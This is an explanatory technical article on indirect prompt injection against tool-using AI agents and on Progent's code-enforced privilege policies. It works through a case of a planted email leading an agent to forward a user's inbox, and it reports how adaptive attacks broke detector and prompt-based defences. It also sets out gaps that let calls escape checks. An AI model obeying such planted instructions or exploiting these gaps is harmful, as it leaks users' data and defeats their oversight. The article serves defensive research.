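# Instruction sandboxing for AI agents and the Progent defence against indirect prompt injection

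## How planted instructions hijack an agent, and why defences moved outside the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, such as searching an inbox, booking a hotel or paying a bill. In doing so, it reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote. An attacker who hides instructions in that text can sometimes get the agent to follow them. Because the agent acts through the user's accounts, it can then send emails or make payments that the user didn't ask for. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

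Instruction sandboxing is a way to contain indirect prompt injection. The agent may read anything, but code outside the model limits its actions to what the user's request calls for, whatever instructions the agent reads later. The name is a loose label, and papers use different terms. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as privilege control. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "system-level defences". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-band", meaning that the check runs outside the stream of text an attacker can write to. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) prefers "agentic access control", and argues that the proposals under that heading are hard to compare because they share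 no formal foundation.

### From a tool result to an action

A language model only produces text. To do anything else, it uses tools, which are functions that a developer provides, such as one for searching email and one for sending it. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.

Shi and colleagues describe the agent as a loop that starts with the user's request, *o*₀. At step *i*, the agent *A* takes the latest text and produces an output, *c*ᵢ = *A*(*o*ᵢ₋₁). If that output is a tool call, the surrounding software runs it in the environment *E* and gets a result, *o*ᵢ = *E*(*c*ᵢ). The result, even if it is an error message from a failed call, goes back to the model, which produces the next output. The loop ends when the model returns an answer or the step budget runs out.

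In their worked example, a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list that Alice emailed. The agent finds the list, which asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account. It looks up the Slack handle and fetches the twenty latest emails. One is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model treats this as another part of the task and calls the email-sending tool, with the attacker as recipient and the inbox as the body. The software runs the call because it is well formed. The agent then posts the summary to Slack as requested, so the user sees a finished job and may never find out about the other email.

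Alice's list also arrived inside a tool result, and the agent was right to act on it. A blanket rule against following instructions in tool results would have stopped the theft, but it would also have kept the agent from completing the task.

Language models operate on text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes, lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Older software had the same problem. In SQL injection, input that a program pasted into a database query could become part of the command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before any input is added. Narisetty and colleagues observe that this structural fix worked where detection had failed, but they explain that it does not carry over directly to language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to separate commands from data, but English has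 no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### Who the attacker is

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the conversation, usually to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the model, and the user is the victim. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect variant in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and on applications they had built.

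Most work on limiting an agent's actions uses the same threat model. The user is honest, so *o*₀ is safe. Any later result may be hostile, since anyone can send an email or post a hotel review. The attacker cannot alter the model, its developer's standing instructions, or the code that enforces the limits.

Within that frame, researchers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. Narisetty and colleagues set a harder test for defences by assuming an attacker who has studied the whole design, including the defence, and crafts inputs against it. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know which defence is running and sees only whether an attempt succeeded.

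The assumption of an honest user also has a weakness. Narisetty and colleagues, following the programmer Simon Willison, point out that an attacker can trick an honest user into pasting hostile text into the request. Every limit derived from that request is then unreliable.

### Three families of defence

Ma and colleagues sort the defences into three families, according to where each steps into the loop.

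Prompt-level defences change the prompt to help the model tell the user's words from other text. Some put special markers around untrusted text, while others repeat the user's request after each tool result, which is called sandwiching. Filter-based defences screen incoming text with a separate classifier or language model and drop or flag anything that looks like an injection. System-level defences restrict what the agent may do rather than what it reads, for example by checking its tool calls against the user's request.

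Some developers train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. Ma and colleagues count part of this work as system-level, but Narisetty and colleagues class it as in-band, along with prompts and filters, because the model's own behaviour still determines whether the instruction is followed. The second classification is more useful for instruction sandboxing. A trained model can be very resistant but may still follow a planted instruction, and training adds no separate code to stop it when that happens.

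### Why detection lost credit

By 2025, many papers on prompt-level and filter-based defences reported an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. The ASR is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Most of these papers measured it with static attacks, which are fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defended system.

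Their automated attacks ran in a loop that proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the outcome, and used the score to propose something better. In one version, a language model mutated the most successful candidates, as in a genetic algorithm. Another used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model itself. A third used the target model's gradients, which requires access to its internals. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

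For the defences aimed at tool-using agents or at injected text in general, the automated search gave these results:

| Defence | Approach | ASR under adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | delimiters separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | model trained on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | separate detector | above 90% |
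| PIGuard | separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | second run with a dummy request, to see whether the same tool calls recur | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly evaluated each one on the test its developers had used. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

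The detectors did poorly because many of the successful injections contained nothing that looked like an attack. They presented the attacker's step as a company procedure, or as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. A classifier that sees such a note out of context has little evidence that it is malicious, and one strict enough to flag it would also flag a good deal of ordinary office mail.

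Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, the detector's confidence score after each try. A casual attacker would do worse, and they grant that detectors still stop unsophisticated attempts. But some prompt-level defences do badly even against attacks that don't adapt. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran fixed indirect injections against thirteen models and found an average attack success rate of 28.0%. Delimiters lowered it to 25.0%, while sandwiching left it at 28.0%.

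Better models help only up to a point. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, in coding environments. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have reached about 99% by the hundredth, so some cases evidently resist for a long time. Still, an inbox that anyone can write to gives an attacker many attempts.

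Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences that rely on the model, or on a second model, to recognise or resist hostile text. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. None of the twelve limits actions through a policy enforced in code. The results are therefore a reason to look for a different kind of defence, but they don't show that such a defence works, which would take separate adaptive tests.

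### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Researchers turned to the reference monitor, an idea about fifty years old. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes it for computers shared by people with different security clearances. The report came from a panel advising the US Air Force, which assumed that some legitimate user would be malicious and able to run any program. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

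Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. With the operating system counted as part of it, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson is also wary of hired "tiger teams" that try to break into a system, because when such a team fails, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown. Half a century later, Nasr and colleagues reach much the same view of tests on language models.

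Saltzer and Schroeder followed in 1975 with design principles, several of which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. The central one is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Complete mediation restates Anderson's requirement that the check run every time. Fail-safe defaults mean the system refuses anything not expressly allowed, and economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part simple.

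Shi and colleagues place the monitor between the model's output *c*ᵢ and the environment *E*, because every outside effect of an agent passes through a tool call, and code can check a call's name and typed arguments exactly against a rule. Together, the rules form a policy that states which tool calls the agent may or may not make, and with which arguments. In the to-do list example, a suitable policy would permit searching for Alice's message, reading recent emails and posting to the user's own Slack account. The call that forwards the inbox matches none of these, so the code refuses it even if the attacker's line has convinced the model.

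The reference monitor fits agents less well in one respect, which is where the permissions come from. On Anderson's machines, an outside authority decided who could see what, and the monitor looked up those decisions. An agent's permissions have to come from the user's request in ordinary language and, in the example, also from Alice's list, which nobody has read when the task begins. Progent uses a language model to interpret the request and revise the policy during the task. Narisetty and colleagues remark that a policy written by a model strains the requirement of verifiability. Verifying that the code enforces its policy does not show that the policy matches what the user wanted, and much of the dispute over these defences is about that match.

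Instruction sandboxing differs from operating-system sandboxing because what it permits depends on the user's request. An operating-system sandbox restricts a program to certain files, devices or network connections, and typically applies the same restrictions whatever the user has asked for. If it lets an email program send mail, the program can usually send it to anyone, including an attacker. Blocking a message to the attacker while allowing one to Alice requires a check that sees the recipient and has some record of whom the user meant to write to. An agent that runs shell commands can benefit from both kinds of sandbox, since they work at different levels.

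### How two benchmarks keep score

Most published evidence on these defences comes from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. Both run agents on simulated tasks with planted attacks, but they measure different things.

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo around four simulated workplaces, each with its own tools and dummy data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill described in a file or counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a certain account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gives the attack cases:

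| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has grown since: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number of combinations as more than 900.

Attack text goes where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will read during the task, such as an email body or a web page. The agent then runs its whole loop, and its calls change the simulated inbox or bank account. Afterwards, a short program checks the final state to see whether the money was transferred or the message sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

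They report three numbers. Clean utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no injection present. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it still completes the user's task, and AgentDojo also requires that the attack have no side effects. The ASR is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo, an agent that posted the summary to Slack but also forwarded the inbox would lower utility under attack and raise the ASR.

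None of these numbers means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, and an incompetent agent has one close to zero. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. The ASR also depends heavily on the attack's wording. Their standard attack on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed the model and the user in neutral terms, and in about 23% when it got either name wrong. A low ASR against one fixed text is therefore weak evidence of safety.

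AgentDojo also gave an early hint that limiting an agent's actions could work. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, then removed the rest. The ASR fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker needs to send or change something. But in 17% of the attack cases, the tools the user's task requires are also enough for the attack, so a useful policy has to check arguments as well as tool names.

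ASB covers more kinds of attack but scores agents more loosely. Zhang and colleagues set up ten scenarios with one agent each, from investment to system administration, with 50 tasks, 20 normal tools and 400 attack tools that are each tied to an attack task. Besides indirect injection, ASB covers direct injection, tampering with an agent's stored memory and hidden triggers in its standing instructions. It counts a task as complete when the agent has used all the required tools. It measures ordinary performance only when no attack is present, and its own list of metrics has no general counterpart to utility under attack.

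ASB's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent uses the attacker's tool. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker has already added that tool to the agent's toolkit, for instance through a marketplace for third-party software. This makes ASB an easier test than AgentDojo for a defence that limits actions. A policy that permits only the task's normal tools blocks the attacker's tool by name, without checking any arguments. In AgentDojo, by contrast, the attacker can often reach the goal with a tool that the user's task needs.

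## The rules Progent checks before every tool call

Because blocking tools by name is not enough, Progent's rules also cover the arguments of a call. Shi and colleagues give each rule in a policy four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Effect | allow or forbid |
| Tool | the name of one tool |
| Conditions | tests on the call's arguments, all of which must hold for the rule to apply |
| Fallback | what happens in place of a blocked call |

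The conditions are ordinary comparisons. They can check whether a number is within an upper limit, whether a value is in a list, or whether text matches a pattern. They can also check the length of an array or one of its elements, and a rule can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay the rent. Leaving out the fallback, a suitable rule would be:

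`allow send_money when { recipient == "landlord", amount <= 900 }`

This rule has no condition on the payment's reference line, so the agent may write anything there. A rule with no conditions at all applies to every call to its tool.

In this grammar, each condition tests a single argument, so a rule can fix the recipient and cap the amount but can't compare two arguments. Allowing several combinations of values may take several rules. For example, if the user also owes the gym 50, the policy needs a second rule, because adding the gym to the first rule's list of recipients would let the agent pay the gym 900.

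### From a tool call to a verdict

Before any tool runs, Progent passes the call through a short procedure, Algorithm 2 in the paper by Shi and colleagues. It takes the current policy *P* and a call *c* to some tool *t*, and it returns either the call itself or a fallback:

1. It selects *P*ₜ, the rules in *P* that name the tool *t*.
2. It sorts *P*ₜ so that forbid rules come before allow rules.
3. It goes through the sorted rules one at a time, replacing the argument names in the conditions with the values in the call. If the agent tries to send 2,000, `amount <= 900` becomes `2000 <= 900`, which is false.
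4. It stops at the first rule whose conditions are all true. If that is an allow rule, it returns *c* unchanged. If it is a forbid rule, it returns the rule's fallback *f* instead.
5. If it reaches the end without finding such a rule, it returns a default fallback, *f*_default, and the call doesn't run.

Because of the sorting, an allow rule can never override a forbid rule in the same policy. Progent permits a call exactly when no forbid rule matches it and at least one allow rule does. Shi and colleagues write the set of permitted calls as *A*(*P*) = {*c* | *P*(*c*) = *c*}, the calls that the procedure returns unchanged. The order in which an author lists the rules does not change this set. It can only affect which fallback the agent receives when two forbid rules match the same call.

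These features are common in access control. Cedar, an existing language for authorisation rules, also denies by default and gives forbid rules precedence. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells a version for agents. Each rule in it has an effect, a scope and conditions that can refer to the tool's parameters, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Progent is more distinctive in that a language model writes and revises the rules during the task, and a solver compares each revision with the previous policy.

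The grammar gives every rule a fallback, but step 4 of the pseudocode only uses the fallback of a forbid rule. If a payment is over the limit in the rent rule, which is an allow rule, the procedure moves on and ends at *f*_default, so the rent rule's own fallback never runs. But Shi and colleagues describe error messages that vary by rule and can explain which condition the arguments broke. Their software presumably collects that explanation in a way the pseudocode leaves out.

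### The fourth step of the to-do list

By the fourth step of the to-do list example, the agent has fetched the recent emails, and the policy has four allow rules. They cover the tools for finding Alice's list, looking up the Slack handle, fetching emails and posting to Slack. The rule for posting to Slack also requires the recipient to be `alice`, the handle the agent looked up.

The attacker's email now leads the model to call `send_email` with the inbox as the body. None of the four rules covers that tool, because the task didn't require sending an email. *P*ₜ is therefore empty, so the procedure goes straight to *f*_default and the email tool never runs. This blocks the attack without anyone having to anticipate it, recognise the attacker's address or notice suspicious wording.

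At the fifth step, the agent calls the Slack tool with `alice` as the recipient. This time *P*ₜ contains one rule and its condition is true, so the procedure returns the call unchanged and the user gets the summary.

The recipient condition would matter if the attacker had asked the agent to send the inbox to a different Slack account. A filter that only removes unneeded tools, like the one Debenedetti and colleagues tried on AgentDojo, would have to leave the Slack tool available, so the message would go out. Progent would check the recipient against the tool's rule and block the call. But fixing the recipient doesn't restrict the text of the message, and a condition on text is much harder to write, because an exact comparison or a pattern can't establish that a message is a fair summary of twenty emails.

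### What the agent hears after a block

When Progent blocks a tool call, its fallback can be to stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or return a message to the agent as though it were the tool's result. Shi and colleagues use the message by default. The message gives the reason for the block, suggests other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original request.

Because the agent receives a message when a call is blocked, the loop continues as it would after any failed call. In the example, this is how the agent gets from the blocked email at step four to the Slack post at step five. Stopping the agent would be simpler, but then anyone able to hijack it could ruin the user's task by provoking a single forbidden call.

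Repeating the user's request resembles prompt sandwiching, which did badly against adaptive attacks, but safety here doesn't depend on the model heeding the reminder. A hijacked model might even treat the suggestion to try other tools as a reason to look for another way to reach the attacker's goal. Progent checks each new attempt in the same way, and it will block a repeated call again as long as the policy hasn't changed.

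The message helps less when the policy wrongly blocks something the task needs. Some evidence comes from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a policy engine from Google that also returns its refusals to the agent, and tests it without attacks on two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, which has long tasks with many steps, the agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, the engine blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, but a permitted call followed only 17 of them, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. Most of those blocks stopped a step that changes something, such as editing a scheduled payment, and the agent had no other way to do it.

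These figures are for a different policy language, so Progent's recovery rates may differ, but the reason for the gap between the benchmarks should also apply to Progent. An agent can recover from a refused call if there is another way to complete the task. After a blocked injection it doesn't need an alternative, because the blocked call was never part of the task.

### What a rule about one call can't express

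Under the same policy, Algorithm 2 returns the same result for the same tool call, regardless of what the agent has done before.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where that matters. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the identical upload command again. The second upload leaks the inventory, but it uses the same tool and arguments as the first, so an unchanged Progent policy would have to permit both or block both. Tether can tell them apart because it keeps a sensitivity label on each file and updates the label when data moves.

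Tiffany and colleagues make a related criticism, that Progent's rules constrain one call at a time and can't refer to an earlier result. Their example is a request to refund "the person who sent me money last week". The right recipient and amount are unknown when the task begins because nobody has read the transaction history. In Sapien's language, a policy written at that point can require the agent to read the history first and then allow it to pay only a sender who appears there.

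Progent deals with this by changing the rules. After the agent has read the history, a language model can write the recipient and the amount into the policy as constants. This rule may be just as tight as Sapien's, but the model that writes it has read the transaction history, where an attacker may have planted text. Sapien's check also uses data from the history, but its test was fixed before the agent read anything. For this kind of request, the two systems differ in whether untrusted data may help shape a rule or only be compared with one.

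How much a rule can control also depends on the tool. The arguments of a `send_money` call show what the call will do. Tiffany and colleagues contrast this with a tool such as `run_python`, whose single argument is a whole program. Checking that program against the user's intention would require program analysis, which conditions on arguments can't perform. Shell commands raise the same problem, since one command can start a script that reads files and contacts other machines. Progent's grammar can express rules for such tools, but these rules tend to permit far too much or almost nothing.

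### Generic policies and what they guarantee

The policy described so far applies to a single task. An organisation may also have standing requirements, for example that no agent may email customer records outside the company. Progent handles these through a generic policy. People write this policy by hand, and it stays the same for every task.

Algorithm 4 combines the generic policy *G* with the task policy *P*. It first runs Algorithm 2 with *G*. If a rule in *G* allows or forbids the call, that decision is final. If no rule in *G* matches, the result is *f*_default, and Algorithm 4 runs Algorithm 2 again with *P*.

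Shi and colleagues claim a property for this arrangement that they call Generic Confinement:

*A*(*G*, *P*) ⊆ *A*(*G*)

In words, every call that the combined policies permit is one that the generic policy permits by itself. This doesn't follow from their definitions. Let *U*(*G*) be the calls that no rule in *G* matches. Algorithm 2 blocks those calls when it runs with *G* alone, so they are not in *A*(*G*). But Algorithm 4 hands them to the task policy, which may allow them. The set of permitted calls is therefore

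*A*(*G*, *P*) = *A*(*G*) ∪ (*U*(*G*) ∩ *A*(*P*)),

and the claim holds only if the task policy allows none of the calls in *U*(*G*).

The stated inclusion fails for a company whose only generic rule forbids email to outside addresses. *G* then has no allow rule, so *A*(*G*) is empty. If a user asks for the week's appointments and the task policy allows the agent to read the calendar, Algorithm 4 correctly permits that call, although it is not in *A*(*G*). The ASB experiments by Shi and colleagues are a simpler counterexample. They used no hand-written generic policy, so *G* was in effect empty. If the inclusion held, the agents could not have made any tool calls, yet they completed about as many tasks as they did with no defence.

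Explicit prohibitions still bind, because Algorithm 4 blocks any call that matches a forbid rule in *G* without checking it against *P*. Shi and colleagues say this just before they state the inclusion, and it may be all they meant. The inclusion would be correct if *A*(*G*) stood for every call that *G* doesn't forbid, but their definition counts only the calls that *G* allows. The error doesn't affect Progent's separate guarantee about policy revisions. *G* stays fixed, so the combined set can't grow unless the task policy's set does.

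Prohibitions are binding only if the implementation distinguishes a forbidden call from one that no rule matches. Algorithm 4 treats a call as unmatched when the result equals *f*_default. If a forbid rule had the same fallback as the default, the procedure would treat the forbidden call as unmatched and go on to the task policy.

Allow rules in a generic policy cause a more practical problem, because the task policy can't narrow them. When *G* allows a call, the procedure returns it at once. If the company adds a rule that lets agents email any colleague, an agent asked to summarise an inbox can do so too, even if the policy model has correctly determined that the task doesn't require sending email. Progent therefore no longer enforces least privilege for those calls, and an attacker can exploit the permission through a planted instruction.

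One remedy is to permit a call only if both policies allow it. AWS does this with what it calls a permissions boundary: AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* defines a user's resulting permissions as the intersection of the boundary and the user's own policy, and an explicit denial in either one wins. The two methods give different results whenever one policy allows a call and the other has no rule for it, and also when *G* allows a call that *P* forbids:

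| Generic policy *G* | Task policy *P* | Progent's Algorithm 4 | Both must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbids | allows | blocked | blocked |
| allows | allows | permitted | permitted |
| allows | forbids, or no match | permitted | blocked |
| no match | allows | permitted | blocked |
| no match | forbids, or no match | blocked | blocked |

If both policies must allow a call, the inclusion is true by construction. Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, offers a version of this by letting one policy "require" another. They proved, in a computer-checked Lean 4 proof, that anything a required policy denies stays denied no matter what other rules the policy author adds. Tether also has a separate "grant" clause that can supply permission only when no local rule matches, similar to how Progent passes unmatched calls down to the task policy. Because the two clauses are separate, the policy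 author has to say whether another policy is meant to limit permissions or add to them.

A ceiling takes more work to write. If both policies had to allow each call, a generic policy containing only the company's prohibition would block everything, so the company would also need allow rules for all the tools its agents might use. The expanded policy would work well as a ceiling, but it would be dangerous under Algorithm 4, because it would permit every call except outside email and the task policy would have no effect. In Progent as described, generic policies are safest when they consist mainly of prohibitions, with allow rules only for calls that would be harmless in any task.

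Progent can also stack several generic policies in order of priority, for instance one each for the organisation, the developer and the user. The first policy with a matching rule determines the outcome. Shi and colleagues say lower layers may further restrict the remaining action space, but this is true only of calls that no higher layer has matched. If a user forbids the agent to email a particular colleague, that rule has no effect when the organisation's higher-priority policy already allows the email. In the AWS scheme, a denial at any of these levels would block the call.

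### How the rules fit into an existing agent

Progent stores its rules in JSON Schema, a standard way to describe which structured data is acceptable. Model providers already format tool calls as JSON, and an existing Python library can test a call against a schema. Shi and colleagues also chose it because language models were trained on so much JSON that they can write syntactically correct rules without further training.

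A rule with correct syntax can still be wrong, and mistakes are easy to make in text patterns. JSON Schema's *Regular Expressions* describes a notation in which an ordinary character matches itself and a full stop matches almost any character. According to a reference page on Mintlify, a host for software documentation, patterns are not anchored, so a match anywhere in the text counts. The pattern `alice` therefore also accepts `malice`. To accept only `alice`, the rule's author has to mark the start and end, as in `^alice$`, or compare the whole value instead.

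A policy can also get an argument's name wrong. Tiffany and colleagues found that one of the policies a language model generated for Sapien misnamed a parameter and so left the real one unconstrained. They note that checking policies against the tools' definitions would catch this.

There are two ways to install Progent. In library mode, a developer adds a few lines to the agent's code that pass its list of tools through a wrapper function. Progent then checks every call to those tools against the policy. Shi and colleagues supply ready-made components that do the wrapping for two popular development kits, LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

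Proxy mode is for people who use an agent but can't or don't want to change its code. Progent runs as a separate server, and the user changes two addresses in the agent's settings so that traffic to the language model and the tools goes through it. The tools have to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Shi and colleagues used this mode with OpenHands, a coding agent, and with a system of one coordinator and six specialised agents built in AutoGen. They applied a single policy to the whole system because all its agents worked for the same user. Separate policies are also possible, and make more sense when different people run the agents.

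In proxy mode, Progent can only check calls that pass through the proxy. Some agents have built-in tools that run inside the program without using MCP, so calls to those tools go unchecked. If a coding agent's shell works that way, a planted instruction can lead the agent to misuse it however strict the policy is. This breaks the old requirement that a reference monitor check every access. The experiments with OpenHands and AutoGen don't measure this gap, because Shi and colleagues moved AgentDojo's tools onto MCP servers, where the proxy could check calls to them. Library mode can also cover built-in tools, but only for someone who can edit the agent's code.

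## How a language model writes and revises the rules

A person can write the rules that Progent enforces when an agent does only a few kinds of job. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, ran Progent with hand-written rules for each type of task. For code generation, the agent could modify the target file but couldn't create, delete or modify any other file.

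A personal assistant gets requests too varied to fit a few types. Paying the rent and paying a plumber use the same tool but need different recipients and amounts, so each needs its own policy. To write one, the user would have to know the tools, the names of their arguments and the rule syntax, and it would often be faster to make the payment personally. Some policies, like the one for Alice's to-do list, can't be written in full beforehand.

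Shi and colleagues therefore keep hand-written rules for standing requirements and have a language model, the policy model, write the rules for each task. It runs separately from the agent model, with its own instructions, although one underlying model can fill both roles. In the August 2025 version of their paper, the policy model does three jobs:

| Job | What the policy model reads | What it returns |
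|---|---|---|
| Write the first policy | tool list, user's request | a list of rules |
| Decide whether an update may be needed | tool list, user's request, the agent's latest tool call | yes or no |
| Revise the policy | tool list, user's request, latest tool call, its result, current rules | yes or no and, if yes, new rules |

### The first policy

The policy model writes the first policy before the agent does anything. It reads the user's request and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. It hasn't read any emails or web pages yet, so an attacker who can only plant text in those can't influence the first policy.

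An attack could come through the tool list, which in ASB includes the attacker's tool. Shi and colleagues found that most of the bad permissions on ASB went to attack tools that closely resembled legitimate ones and seemed relevant to the task. They doubt that a person could have told the attack tools from the legitimate ones without knowing which tools to trust.

Under its instructions, the policy model should drop every tool the request doesn't require, unless a required tool needs its output. For the remaining tools, it should restrict an argument only if the request contains explicit information about it. If the user gives a full account number, the rule can require exactly that number. If the user gives a date without a year, the rule should fix only the day and month. If the user gives a person's name but the tool needs an email address, the policy model should leave the address unrestricted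 for now.

The ban on guessing prevents rules that would block the user's task because of a wrong address or year. But it also makes the first policy loose wherever the request is vague. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the policy model can infer that the task needs the payment tool, but not the recipient or the amount. The first policy then allows a payment of any amount to anyone, including one that an attacker has requested in the same file.

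The first policy can also be too strict. The request about Alice's to-do list justifies finding her email but not posting to Slack, so a policy based on it alone would block the rest of the task. In both cases, the agent finds the missing information only after it starts reading.

### Deciding on an update before reading the result

After a tool call, the policy model first looks at the call, without seeing the result, and decides whether the result could help make the rules more accurate. It should answer yes if the call may turn up an important detail that the request lacks, such as a recipient or a file's ID, or if the user asked the agent to follow instructions kept in the place it is reading. It should answer no if the call carries out part of the task instead of gathering information.

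The policy model reads the result and proposes new rules only if the answer is yes. The new rules can be narrower or wider than the old ones.

In the to-do list example, opening Alice's email should get a yes because the user asked the agent to do what is on the list. The policy model can then permit the tools that the list requires. Looking up the Slack handle should also get a yes, and the policy model can use the result to restrict the recipient to `alice`. Posting the summary should get a no because it completes the task.

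This order keeps the text of a result from influencing the decision to reopen the rules. Suppose the agent sends an email and gets back an error message that contains planted text. If the policy model has already decided not to reopen the rules, it never reads the message, so the text can't change them. To influence the rules, an attacker has to plant text where the agent looks for information.

Indirect prompt injections usually arrive in the results of calls that read relevant emails, files and web pages. The policy model should answer yes for exactly these calls, so the order provides the least protection where hostile text is most likely.

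Once the policy model reads the result, the August 2025 version relies on that model's judgment. The model gets a warning that the result may contain malicious content and an instruction to use only benign data related to the user's request. This is close to the task that a hijacked agent model has just failed. The policy model has some advantages, since the warning is explicit and it only has to write rules, but it still has to separate data from instructions in ordinary language.

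The decision about whether to update isn't fully protected from attackers either. The policy model sees the agent's tool call, which the agent wrote after reading earlier results. If one of those results hijacked the agent, the attacker's words can reach the policy model through the call's arguments. The policy model's instructions also let it leave the rules unchanged after reading a result, so planted text in that result might persuade it to keep a loose rule that it would otherwise have tightened.

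### What updates achieved with the models of 2024 and 2025

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues compared six policy models on AgentDojo, with policy updates on and off. GPT-4o was the agent model in every run. The six policy models date from July 2024 to February 2025, so all are well behind current ones.

| Policy model | Clean utility, updates off | Clean utility, updates on | ASR, updates off | ASR, updates on |
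|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 76.3% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.1% | 76.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 63.9% | 63.9% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 64.9% | 2.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.8% | 64.9% | 2.5% | 13.8% |

With no defence, clean utility was 79.4% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 41.2%. GPT-4o's first policies alone cut the ASR to 3.8%, and those of the other five models did about as well. A weak model may write a poor first policy, but AgentDojo's attackers can't make that policy worse, because the model writes it before seeing any of their text.

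Shi and colleagues helped the policy models by using a generic policy that allowed read-only tools the agents often need, so the policy models mostly had to decide about tools that send or change something. The generic policy probably raised utility, since a policy model could not block those read-only tools by mistake.

The agent still completes fewer tasks under fixed policies. Without a defence, it completed 77 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, compared with 68 under GPT-4o's initial policies and 59 under those written by GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When GPT-4o updated the policies, the total rose to 74.

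The biggest gain was in the Slack suite, where updates by GPT-4o raised clean utility from 61.9% to 90.5%, or from 13 to 19 of the 21 tasks. Some of the calls these tasks need can't be inferred from the request, so the policy model had to widen the rules during the task. Security fell only slightly, from no successful attacks in 105 cases to one.

In the banking suite, updates mainly improved security. Some requests leave out details such as the recipient of a payment, which made the first policies too broad. Once GPT-4o could fill in those details, the attack success rate fell from 9.7% to 2.8% (from 14 to 4 of 144 attack cases).

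With the four weaker policy models, updates raised the ASR and added at most four completed tasks. Llama was the worst case, with successful attacks rising from none to 37 of 105 on Slack and from 3 to 46 of 144 in banking. These were AgentDojo's ordinary attacks, which are written to mislead the agent rather than the policy model, but Llama evidently still granted many of the permissions they needed.

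Shi and colleagues suggested that the weaker models couldn't reason well enough about security, or lacked the safety training to recognise malicious instructions. They recommended using a strong policy model, and turning updates off if the request already contains enough information. At that point, Progent's security during updates depended heavily on which model wrote the rules.

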